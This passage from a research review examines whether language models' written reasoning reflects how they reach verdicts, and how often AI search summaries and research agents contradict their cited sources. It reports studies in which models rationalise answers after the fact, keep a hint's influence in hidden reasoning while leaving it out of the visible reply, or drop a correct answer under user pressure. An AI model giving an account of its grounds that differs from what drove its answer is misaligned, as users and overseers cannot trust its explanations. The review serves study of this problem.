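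The steering also continued through the tokens of the final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that stopping the steering just before the answer would help to distinguish the two effects. Their results were also much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. For that model, the probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task.

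Larger reasoning models can nevertheless settle on easy answers early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from any point in their reasoning. In 215 of 522 responses to general-knowledge exam questions, the confidence of the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 90% or higher throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

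The models reasoned more genuinely on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the probe's accuracy rose gradually over the course of the reasoning. Some changes of mind were real even on the easier exam questions. In a question about Python, the probe's prediction switched at about the point where the model's reasoning identified the version as Python 3 rather than Python 2. Reconsiderations and similar turns were less than half as common, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout.

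The pattern also appears in smaller open models, with large differences between tasks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when the right answer became probable inside the network with when it appeared in the text, across nine of these models. The two matched on 61.9% of reasoning steps. Of the mismatches detected, 58.0% occurred while the internal signal was barely changing. Replacing the text at such steps had almost no effect on accuracy. However, the measure tracks the *right* answer rather than the one the model gave, so it provides little evidence about how models arrive at wrong verdicts.

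### The car wash again

Jo's July 2026 study of the car wash question does concern a wrong verdict. Jo counted how often Qwen3-8B recommended walking and also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle was used to predict, from the activations just before the recommendation, whether Qwen3-8B would answer "walk" or "drive".

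The oracle output "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that went on to recommend walking. On unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it did so 17% of the time, so something about walking was detectable before the model wrote its recommendation. But the oracle also output "walk" for 5 of the 6 responses that went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides it.

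That may be right, but a signal that appears before both recommendations can't by itself show that the model has committed to one. Recipes are also a weak comparison. A better control would be a similar question about a short trip for which the model readily recommends driving, to check that the oracle isn't just responding to the topic. The oracle was also unreliable. When Jo asked it an open-ended question about what answer the model was going to give, it got only 2 of 16 right, even though the text it examined included the recommendation. When Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive", it got 11 right.

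### Is a readable answer a decision?

In November 2026, Han, Kim and Jeon replied to this line of research in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, arguing that a probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write. A model writes the names of candidates as it weighs them, and just before each name the network must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, a probe will find the answer whether or not the model has decided on it.

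The test used artificial logic puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the time. Guessing would give a probe the final answer about 18% of the time, and the probe did no better than that (18.2%) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe were detecting a settled decision, its accuracy should not have dropped so soon after the model wrote the answer.

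The main test looked at the token just before the model named a *wrong* candidate, at a stage when it had not yet named the right one. Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the next candidate named, M, and another to predict the final answer, F. They subtracted from each the accuracy that guessing would give:

gap = (accuracy on M − chance for M) − (accuracy on F − chance for F)

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gap was (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The probes could predict which name was coming next but could barely predict how the puzzle would end. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was similar, with a gap of 0.575.

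A probe can also fail because it is too weak. To test for this, the researchers added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 0.317, so the probe would have detected a natural signal of that size and form. It could still have missed a fainter signal, or one that the network encodes differently.

They also report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with its hidden reasoning switched on, and used probes that, like Boppana and colleagues', read all the text so far. They looked only at points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. At the main layer they examined, the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63. The final-answer probe was well above its baseline even before the model had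 mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer 11.5% of the time, so it was detecting the model's own answer and not just the correct one.

Han and colleagues can't say why the results differ, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but some of the probes failed to train on the puzzles. They also couldn't establish cause. Their steering method failed a basic check, because it changed none of 400 answers when they applied it right where the model gives its answer. In a more exploratory test, they copied the network's state from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. This changed the next name as intended in 70% of cases, but changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they did nothing.

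The objection is weaker against Cox and colleagues' probe, because they read the activations at the colon, where the model normally begins its reasoning next rather than giving an answer. But their probe could be detecting a property of the question that happens to predict the answer, such as a sentence sounding implausible. Cox and colleagues accept roughly this reading, and argue that such a concept can count as a pre-committed answer if it determines the verdict. The evidence on whether it does comes from the steering results, so it matters a great deal where the steering acted.

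The evidence that models settle on an answer before they reason is good for easy questions and weak for puzzles that need several steps. An early signal is best read as a tendency toward one answer. To show that this tendency is a decision, researchers would have to change it before the reasoning starts, leave the rest of the text alone, and find that the verdict changes.

### Rationalising when nobody asked for it

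This can happen without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The correct answer is "Yes" for exactly one question in each pair. The prompt told the models to reason before answering, so these were evidence-first answers.

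In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to compare the locations of the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned from the hemispheres and correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "No" in 126 of 200. In one of those incorrect answers, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model was finding reasons for "No".

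Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the mistakes matched a general bias towards "Yes" or "No" on that kind of question. By this strict standard, they counted 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were far lower for models that reason at length, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without thinking and 0.04% with a short thinking budget.

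An innocent explanation for some of these cases is that changing the order of the names may change which facts the model recalls, and the different facts may then lead it to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't be the full explanation, partly because their probes found some of the bias in the network before the reasoning began. They do not claim to have settled whether the model recalled the facts or reached its answer first.

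Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing research shows that a model can work backwards. The researchers traced which internal features led to which outputs and found that a model writing verse chose a rhyme before writing the line that would end in it. As Jo describes the work, they also found that a model given a hint could construct its reasoning to reach the suggested answer, even though it wrote the reasoning first. These analyses cover particular examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

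### Hidden reasoning and the displayed answer

When a model's reasoning is hidden, its reasons can be disconnected from its verdict within that reasoning, or between that reasoning and the reply the user sees.

There is strong evidence that hidden reasoning can determine the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason about a passage in which one fact had been changed, such as Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. They then restored the original passage and asked for an answer. When the models continued directly from their old reasoning, they repeated its outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of cases. On one dataset, GPT-OSS 20B followed the correct passage in only 24.0% of cases, compared with 78.0% when a separate request gave it the old reasoning first and the passage last.

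Most of the reasoning's influence came from its conclusion. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning preserved nearly all of its benefit. If the same holds for chatbots, the end of the hidden reasoning largely determines the verdict.

But writing an explanation in the visible reply can change the answer. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the conclusion of a model's hidden reasoning, then made the model either answer at once or write an explanation first. For most of the six models, about 30% of answers on GPQA differed between the two conditions. In one example about Tunisia, the hidden reasoning ended with option B, and the model chose B when it had to answer immediately but A when it explained itself first.

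This is close to an order-swap test with hidden reasoning switched on, but the tampering probably exaggerates the effect, because a model has good reason to reconsider when its reasoning ends in an unsupported conclusion. On an easier set of factual questions, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model changed only about 5% of its answers. QwQ-32B followed the altered conclusion less than 20% of the time, possibly because the rest of its reasoning still supported the original one.

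Pressure from a user can make a model's reply contradict its reasoning without any tampering. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models' answers up to eight times without giving them new evidence. In one conversation, the user asked only "Are you sure?". Qwen3-32B worked through the question again in its hidden reasoning and confirmed that the answer was C, but replied with D. Among the questions on which this model eventually switched to a wrong answer, its reasoning was still right at the first switch in about half the cases, compared with 13% to 15% when thinking was off.

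The researchers conclude that reasoning creates this gap, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. On their general-knowledge set, the model switched to a wrong answer on 12.0% of questions with thinking on and 30.1% with it off. It therefore gave right reasoning but a wrong reply on about 6% of questions with thinking and 4% without. Thinking mainly made the model harder to talk out of a right answer, reducing other switches from about 26% of questions to 6%.

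A model's hidden reasoning and its reply may give different grounds for the same verdict. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 responses in which 12 open models chose the wrong answer that a hint had suggested. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning but not in the reply. This rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In only 0.5% of the responses did such words appear in the reply but not in the hidden reasoning.

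These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and because some models would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain as noise. A reader who sees only the reply will often miss a consideration that the model had written down.

Comparing whole explanations can also miss the detail that decides the verdict. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), pairs of responses that reached opposite answers to the same question had reasoning nearly as similar as pairs that agreed, with GPT-4o the only clear exception. This could mean that the reasoning didn't drive the answers, or that the explanations differed in a small but decisive detail. For example, two explanations about the footbridge could be identical except that one has "March" and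 the other "August", and that difference would justify opposite verdicts.

### When changing the order changes only the text

The case for evidence-first answers assumes that the verdict is still open when the model starts to write. Suppose instead that it has effectively settled on a verdict V. Then p(V | Q, E) is close to 1 for every explanation E that the model is likely to write, and the evidence-first probability is

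Σ p(E | Q) × p(V | Q, E) ≈ Σ p(E | Q) = 1

The verdict-first probability is also close to 1, so the new order changes what the reader sees but not the model's verdict.

This fits the order-swap results reasonably well. Qwen2.5-7B did far better on multi-step arithmetic when it wrote its working first, so it can't have settled on most of those answers beforehand. Where a model can classify a document or recall a fact without written working, changing the order is less likely to change the answer. Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that the model settled on its verdict for bad reasons. It may have compared the footbridge dates correctly before its first token, in which case giving the verdict first does no harm.

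A model with hidden reasoning has usually reached its verdict before the visible reply begins, although Xiong and colleagues' results suggest exceptions on hard questions. If the verdict came from a bias towards "No" or a hint in the prompt, moving it to the end of the reply won't remove that influence, but will make the verdict look as though it followed from the evidence.

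## How often sourced AI summaries contradict their own citations

Outsiders can check a commercial system's answer against the pages it cites, even though they can't see how it reached its verdict. Several groups have done this at scale since 2025, mostly with Google's AI Overviews. Their results differ widely, partly because they counted different kinds of faults.

### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

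Xu and colleagues ran the largest of these audits, collecting 7,583 overviews from trending searches in March and April 2026. Every search came from one place in Virginia, with a fresh browser profile. Just over half of the searches were about sport.

An overview can get one fact right and the next one wrong, so the researchers checked facts one at a time. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, broke each overview into claims that state a single fact and make sense on their own. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, for instance, became 13 claims, one of them that ABC would broadcast the event. The model then received the claims with the full text of the cited pages, and gave each claim one of five labels. This produced 98,020 labels for 7,491 overviews. (The other 92 overviews had no checkable claims or cited only social media.)

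| Label | Meaning | Example from the audit | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited page reports | 84.61% |
| Vague | The cited pages support the claim in broader or less exact terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that a cited page gives for the 2025 ceremony | 4.36% |
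| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024, according to Netflix, but from 2023 according to *The Hollywood Reporter* | 1.39% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though a cited page explains that it will loop around without entering orbit | 2.66% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026, though the cited pages name only other sellers | 6.98% |

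Claims labeled Incorrect contradict their citations, while those labeled Omitted are unsupported. Ambiguous claims agree with one cited page and conflict with another, so whether they count as contradictions depends on the definition. Counting them raises the contradiction rate from 2.7% to 4.1%.

The boundary between supported and unsupported claims is also unclear. The claim about the 2026 Oscars counts as supported, although the page that gave the time was about the previous year's ceremony. Counting Vague claims as faulty would raise the overall share of faulty claims from 11.0% to 15.4%.

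In 41.9% of the overviews, every claim had support. In 2.7%, fewer than half did. The paper doesn't report how many overviews contained at least one contradicted claim, but with 2,609 Incorrect claims in 7,491 overviews, the share can't be above 35%. It's probably well below that, because faulty claims seem to cluster. If they fell at random on overviews of 13 claims each, only about 22% of overviews would have none, roughly half the actual figure. (Overviews vary in length, which explains part of the difference.)

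### What the claim checker could miss

Two people checked the extraction step on 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, or about one in six. It missed one of them in the NFL example, where the overview lists ESPN first among the broadcasters but the 13 extracted claims leave out that ESPN would broadcast the draft.

The audit may have skipped many short verdicts because of how it extracted claims. The extraction prompt contains the text of the overview but not the search query, and it limits claims to those a reader can understand in isolation. A bare "No" at the top of an overview doesn't qualify unless the model can infer the question from the rest of the text. The prompt also excludes advice, which would rule out a verdict such as "Don't take it". The audit's rates therefore mostly describe the claims that come after the verdicts.

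In a separate check of the model's labels, two people relabelled 100 claims, 20 for each label. After settling their disagreements, they matched the model on 98, including all 60 with a label that indicates a fault. But with only 20 claims per label, a model that labels all 20 correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 14%. The reviewers also worked from the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support on a page it had overlooked.

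A larger uncertainty comes from the 14.2% of links that the crawler skipped, which lead to sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. Of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 59.9% came from overviews that cited at least one skipped page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share of faulty claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

That assumption is too generous. A Facebook post might support a claim that no other page mentions, but if a page the team did read contradicts the claim, the post could only move it from Incorrect to Ambiguous. If the unread pages supported only the Omitted claims, the share of faulty claims would be about 6.7%, and the 4.1% that conflict with a cited page would not change.

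Live data also inflates the rate slightly. Only 48% of claims in the Climate category had support, because many of those searches were for the weather. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the crawler reached the cited page, sometimes days later. Climate supplied 128 of the overviews, so if they were of average length, they added less than one percentage point to the rate.

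The paper's October 2026 version includes a check on repeated searches, since about half of the searches used queries that trended on more than one day. Giving every distinct query equal weight barely changed the results, with 2.63% of claims Incorrect and 6.78% Omitted. When successive searches for the same query on different days both produced an overview, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases.

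### Oumi's study for the New York Times

In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported on a study it had commissioned from Oumi, a startup whose products include tools for building models that detect unsupported claims. The study found much less support for the overviews' claims. The study used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI developed to test models. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

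GPT-5 judged whether each overview contained the right answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited sources supported everything in it. In the February test, 91% of the overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The cited sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

An overview could fail the stricter test because of a single unsupported detail, even if that detail is true. The footbridge answer would fail because of its unsupported claim about inspectors, even though its verdict is right. HallOumi++ has more specific labels, including "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" and "lie", but Oumi published only the share of claims that were supported. The other third therefore mixes contradictions with claims that may well be true. Oumi calls all of these claims hallucinated, which makes them sound worse than the evidence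 shows.

According to the *Times* article, republished as The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two tests, but the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, so Gemini 3's answers were harder to check even though more of them were correct.

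The newspaper's examples include different kinds of fault. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview said there was no record of his induction, so its verdict contradicted the page it linked to, the organisation's website, which lists him. For Bob Marley's museum, the overview gave the opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. It cited an undated Facebook post, an imprecise travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the claim would probably count as Ambiguous under Xu's scheme. When a Toronto data analyst asked when Hulk Hogan had died, the overview said, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." This contradicted a news story about his death just below it on the search page, but the article doesn't make clear whether the overview had cited that story.

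Some errors look like misreading. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an overview that found the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river west of the town. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes another that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date.

### Google's objections

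Google told the *Times* that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and its questions don't resemble real searches. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) includes a fuller statement, in which a spokesperson also objected to using "one AI to grade another".

The complaint about wrong answers in SimpleQA affects every figure that depends on which overviews were right, including the 91% and the 39%. The 67% is unaffected because checking whether a cited page supports a claim doesn't involve SimpleQA's answer key. Oumi also replies that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version of SimpleQA, made by Google, are within about 3% of their scores on the original.

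Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI selected SimpleQA questions that at least one model had got wrong, so they should produce more errors than everyday searches. This makes the *Times*'s estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour doubtful. The estimate also seems to assume that every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues saw one for 13.7% of trending searches, and at that rate the same calculation gives about 7 million wrong answers an hour.

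The objection to AI grading applies to nearly all large audits, including Xu's. The remedy is to check the grader by hand, but Oumi did little of this. On 25 accurate overviews, it found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi also has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking, and it advertises its platform in its account of the study. A larger check by someone else would therefore be useful, though Oumi's commercial interest isn't a reason to dismiss the results.

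### Why the two studies disagree

Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims, and Oumi for 67%. Google's system probably changed little between February and April, so most of the gap likely comes from differences in their methods.

The most important difference may be how much of each source the checkers read. Many links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage on a page, called a text fragment. Oumi checked claims against only those fragments, while Xu's team used the whole page. Suppose an overview of the footbridge case links to the sentence in the engineer's report about the reopening on 2 March, and adds that the bridge has not closed since. If the next sentence of the report confirms this, Xu's method would find the confirmation but Oumi's would miss it.

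Oumi made this choice because the fragment is what Google presents as the basis for the claim. But it acknowledges that it doesn't know what text Gemini received, and that the model may have used other parts of the page or sources that Google didn't list. A missing fragment makes it harder for a reader to check a claim quickly, but it is weak evidence that the model made the claim up.

The two studies also divided the text differently. Oumi describes checking each sentence, whereas Xu's team split sentences into single claims. If one of the four claims in a sentence lacks support, the whole sentence fails under Oumi's method, but three of the four claims pass under Xu's. The questions differed too. Trending news and sport probably get more coverage on the cited pages than the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

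Oumi also kept only overviews in which every link led to a fragment it could find, and it doesn't report how many remained. The *Times* mentions 5,380 cited sources across the analysis, little more than one per question, so Oumi may have fully checked far fewer than 4,326 overviews.

Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, and the other study found that 39% were both right and fully supported. These figures are close partly by coincidence. A longer overview has more chances to fail, so many claims with a low error rate can produce the same percentage as a few claims with a high one. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether the overviews were right.

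### Baby care and pregnancy

A contradiction is easier to notice when two answers appear on the same page. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. An AI overview appeared for 84% of them. For 322 searches, Google also showed a featured snippet, an extract from a web page displayed as a direct answer. Human reviewers judged whether the overview and the snippet were consistent.

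The paired answers were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases, but only 1.8% of the pairs, or about six, gave opposite answers such as "safe" and "unsafe". Another 18.7% gave different numbers, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious a risk was or which conditions applied. Among yes/no questions, 11.1% had opposite answers, which appears to be only 4 questions out of 36, based on the percentages. One conflict was about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, where the wrong answer could be dangerous because of the risk of listeria.

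The audit didn't test whether the overviews contradict their own citations, because the snippet usually isn't the overview's source. Xu and colleagues nonetheless cite the audit as evidence of inconsistencies between overviews and cited sources. A conflict between an overview and a snippet also doesn't show which answer is wrong.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews that were in the code of the results pages but that Google had hidden from users. When a snippet was present, 31% of the hidden overviews agreed with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Google therefore seems to filter out some of the worst answers, so an audit of what users see measures the model and the filter together.

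### Chat assistants and research agents

Products that write longer answers seem to do worse, although audits of them rarely separate contradictions from missing support. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of models with web access by Kevin Wu and colleagues, which found that between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. They also cite a 2024 audit of ChatGPT's search feature by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, which found that the feature confidently misattributed quotations in most of the cases tested. Misattribution is a different fault from contradiction, since an accurate quotation can still be credited to the wrong publisher.

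*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with links. The study gave 14 models the same kind of task and tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence citing it. A judge model assessed relevance and support. The table shows some of the results.

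| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links nearly always lead somewhere sensible, so a reader who checks only that can easily overlook the problem measured by the low figures in the last column. As with AI Overviews, newer models' claims were not always better supported by their citations. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5.

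The share of cited facts that passed also fell as the agents did more research. With a limit of two tool calls, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited facts passed, compared with 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

Not all of the failures are contradictions. A fact failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, and Onweller and colleagues don't report these cases separately. The test was also strict. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software treated it as the source for every earlier sentence in the passage without its own link, even if the sentence was the model's own inference. If a sentence cited two pages, the judge checked it against each page separately, so a conclusion that needed both could fail twice.

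The paper describes 130 research questions, but each model seems to have been tested on only 30. The share of questions on which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. A sample that small would make the differences between similar models unreliable.

A better design would record separately which source an answer cites for each statement and which sources support it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues do this in DeepTRACE, an audit framework for AI search engines and research agents. It can distinguish a claim that no source supports from one supported by a source other than the one cited.

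Human checking becomes less dependable as the material gets harder. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level expertise to judge claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time. So even if people and a model agree closely on facts about the Oscars, either could still be unreliable on a technical report.

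### Opening verdicts and the rest of the answer

None of these audits reports how often an answer's opening verdict contradicts the rest of the answer. Individual examples are easy to find, such as the systems that said 2027 was not next year and then gave dates showing that it was.

Checking claims one at a time against sources is also a poor way to find this fault. For example, the self-contradicting answer about the Ellerby footbridge reads, "No. According to the report, the bridge reopened on 2 March 2019 and has not closed since." Xu's method would probably discard the "No", because it isn't a complete claim, and label the two remaining claims Clear. The answer would then count as fully supported even though its verdict is wrong.

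Hu and colleagues came closest to a suitable measurement. Google highlights part of most overviews, and in the example they show, it highlights the opening sentence. They compared the highlighted text with the whole answer and found that it was the most relevant part in 95.5% of cases, but they didn't check whether it agreed with the rest. Highlighted passages conflicted with each other more often than whole answers did (40.7% against 32.3%), so someone who reads only the highlights is more likely to see a conflict, possibly because the conditions that would reconcile the two answers are further down.

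The audits also can't show whether putting the verdict first caused any of the faults they counted. All recorded answers as the products gave them, and none compared those answers with an evidence-first version. They don't report whether errors were more common in opening sentences than in later ones, and even that pattern could arise because opening sentences make harder claims. They also can't show whether the model did any hidden reasoning before writing. When the overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, the model may have committed to "no" too early, or it may never have received the part of the page with his name.

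An order-swap test could help distinguish these explanations if both versions used the same questions and retrieved text. Outsiders can run this test on a model they supply with documents themselves. Only Google can run it on AI Overviews, because nobody else controls the instructions or knows exactly which text the model receives.

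## Why a conclusion departs from its sources

Suppose someone asks whether the Ellerby footbridge was open in May 2019. A search summary reads, "No. The footbridge reopened on 2 March 2019", and links to the engineer's report, which describes the bridge as open. The model may have settled on "No" too early, drawn on its training data about the January closure, or relied on a different page. It may also have linked to a page it never used. The "No" might even be right, for a reason the summary leaves out.

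Reading the summary more closely won't separate these explanations. Experiments that change one thing at a time can.

### When the model already has an answer

A model's knowledge from training may not match the documents it receives. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four situations: both are right, only the model's knowledge is right, only the documents are right, or neither is reliable. If a model trusts its own knowledge when only the documents are right, its answer will be wrong and will contradict its source.

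Researchers create such conflicts deliberately. Dai and colleagues asked about facts newer than February 2023, such as the A18 chip in the iPhone 16, so that the model's knowledge would be out of date. They made documents false by replacing the right name with another of the same kind, such as A17 for A18. They usually also wrote the model's supposed knowledge into the prompt. This makes different models comparable, but it turns the test into a choice between two texts.

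In *RAG-Stress* (October 2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues asked 15 systems each question without documents to test what the systems remembered, and kept the questions that each system got right. They then put a wrong answer into one supporting passage and asked again with the documents. In their example, they changed the place where an institute was founded from Northbridge to Southbridge.

One prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The other told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table shows how often the systems switched to the planted answer on trivia questions.

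| Systems | Told to trust the documents | Told to prefer own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

In one case, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. When given a passage that named "Uncharted" instead, it switched its answer under the first prompt but kept it under the second.

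These figures measure how often a false document displaced a right answer. To study citation contradictions, we need to know how often answers departed from the document instead. Even when told to trust the documents, the seven large models gave the planted answer only about 22% of the time. Most of their other answers presumably conflicted with the edited passage, so citing that passage would have created a contradiction. But some may have been noncommittal, and the unedited passages may still have supported the true answer.

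A smaller check by the same team is closer to the footbridge case, where the document is right and the model is wrong. It gave two 8-billion-parameter models unaltered passages for questions they had failed without documents. The models then answered correctly 70% to 73% of the time under either prompt. Their own beliefs can explain at most the 27% to 30% of answers marked wrong, and probably fewer, because a model can also misread a passage and the scoring rejected some right answers with unusual wording. Telling these models to trust the documents raised the share of planted falsehoods they adopted by 10 to 14 percentage points, and did not clearly help them correct their own errors.

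### When the sources disagree

If a search returns conflicting pages, a model can take its verdict from one and its details from another. The details then contradict the verdict, even though each has a source.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, took 500 ambiguous questions from the AmbigDocs dataset and added false and irrelevant documents to test how well models handle conflicts. One question is about Michael Jordan's year of birth. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, so both answers are right, but a doctored document gives 1998. On average, a question had 2.20 right answers and 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 supported a right answer and the rest were false or irrelevant.

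A response counted as correct if it gave every right answer and none that came only from the false documents. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen2.5-72B 20.6%. Wang and colleagues also gave each document to a separate copy of the model and had the copies debate, but this raised Llama's score only to 34.4%.

Wang and colleagues then took 200 questions with two right answers and gave one answer a single supporting document and the other between one and three. Llama's score fell by up to 8% as the support became more uneven, which they attribute to the model leaving out the answer with fewer documents. In another set of 200 questions, they added up to three false documents, and the score fell by 46%.

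These are 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. The scoring also treats missing and false answers alike, so it doesn't show how often a model combined one page's verdict with another page's details. The results do suggest that the number of pages behind an answer influences the model. If several websites repeated a newspaper's forecast that the footbridge would stay shut until June, they could outweigh one engineer's record of what happened.

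### A right answer with missing evidence

Sometimes a conclusion seems to conflict with its sources because the answer leaves out the source that supports it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by hiding pairs of facts in book text of up to a million characters. For example, a model might have to work out which character can't eat brandade from one line saying that Stuart is vegan and another saying that brandade contains fish. The model had to give the answer and the numbers of the supporting lines.

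On average, the models gave the right answer 76.2% of the time, but both the right answer and the right evidence only 49.9% of the time. About a third of the right answers therefore came with wrong or incomplete evidence. Both figures come from the same responses, so the difference doesn't mean that asking for evidence made the answers worse.

GPT-5 cited each of the two lines more than 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the character 64.6% of the time and the other line only 21.4%. A model that already knows what is in brandade may not need the other line, in which case the missing citation shows where it relied on its own knowledge.

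One variant of the test made the second fact false, for example by stating that black coffee contains milk. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 69.2%, and the joint score fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of accuracy and GPT-OSS-120B about 17, although the percentages in the paper's main text for the latter, 28% and 8%, imply 20. These two models may well have relied on facts learned in training. Most of the right answers stayed right, however, so the models either used the false statement or guessed the character with the most relevant diet.

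When the text contradicted the model's knowledge, the gap between the two scores narrowed slightly on average, from 26.3 points to 25.2, although the abstract describes it as widening.

The required format put the line numbers before the answer, so writing the verdict first can't explain the missing evidence, except perhaps in models that had already reached an answer in hidden reasoning.

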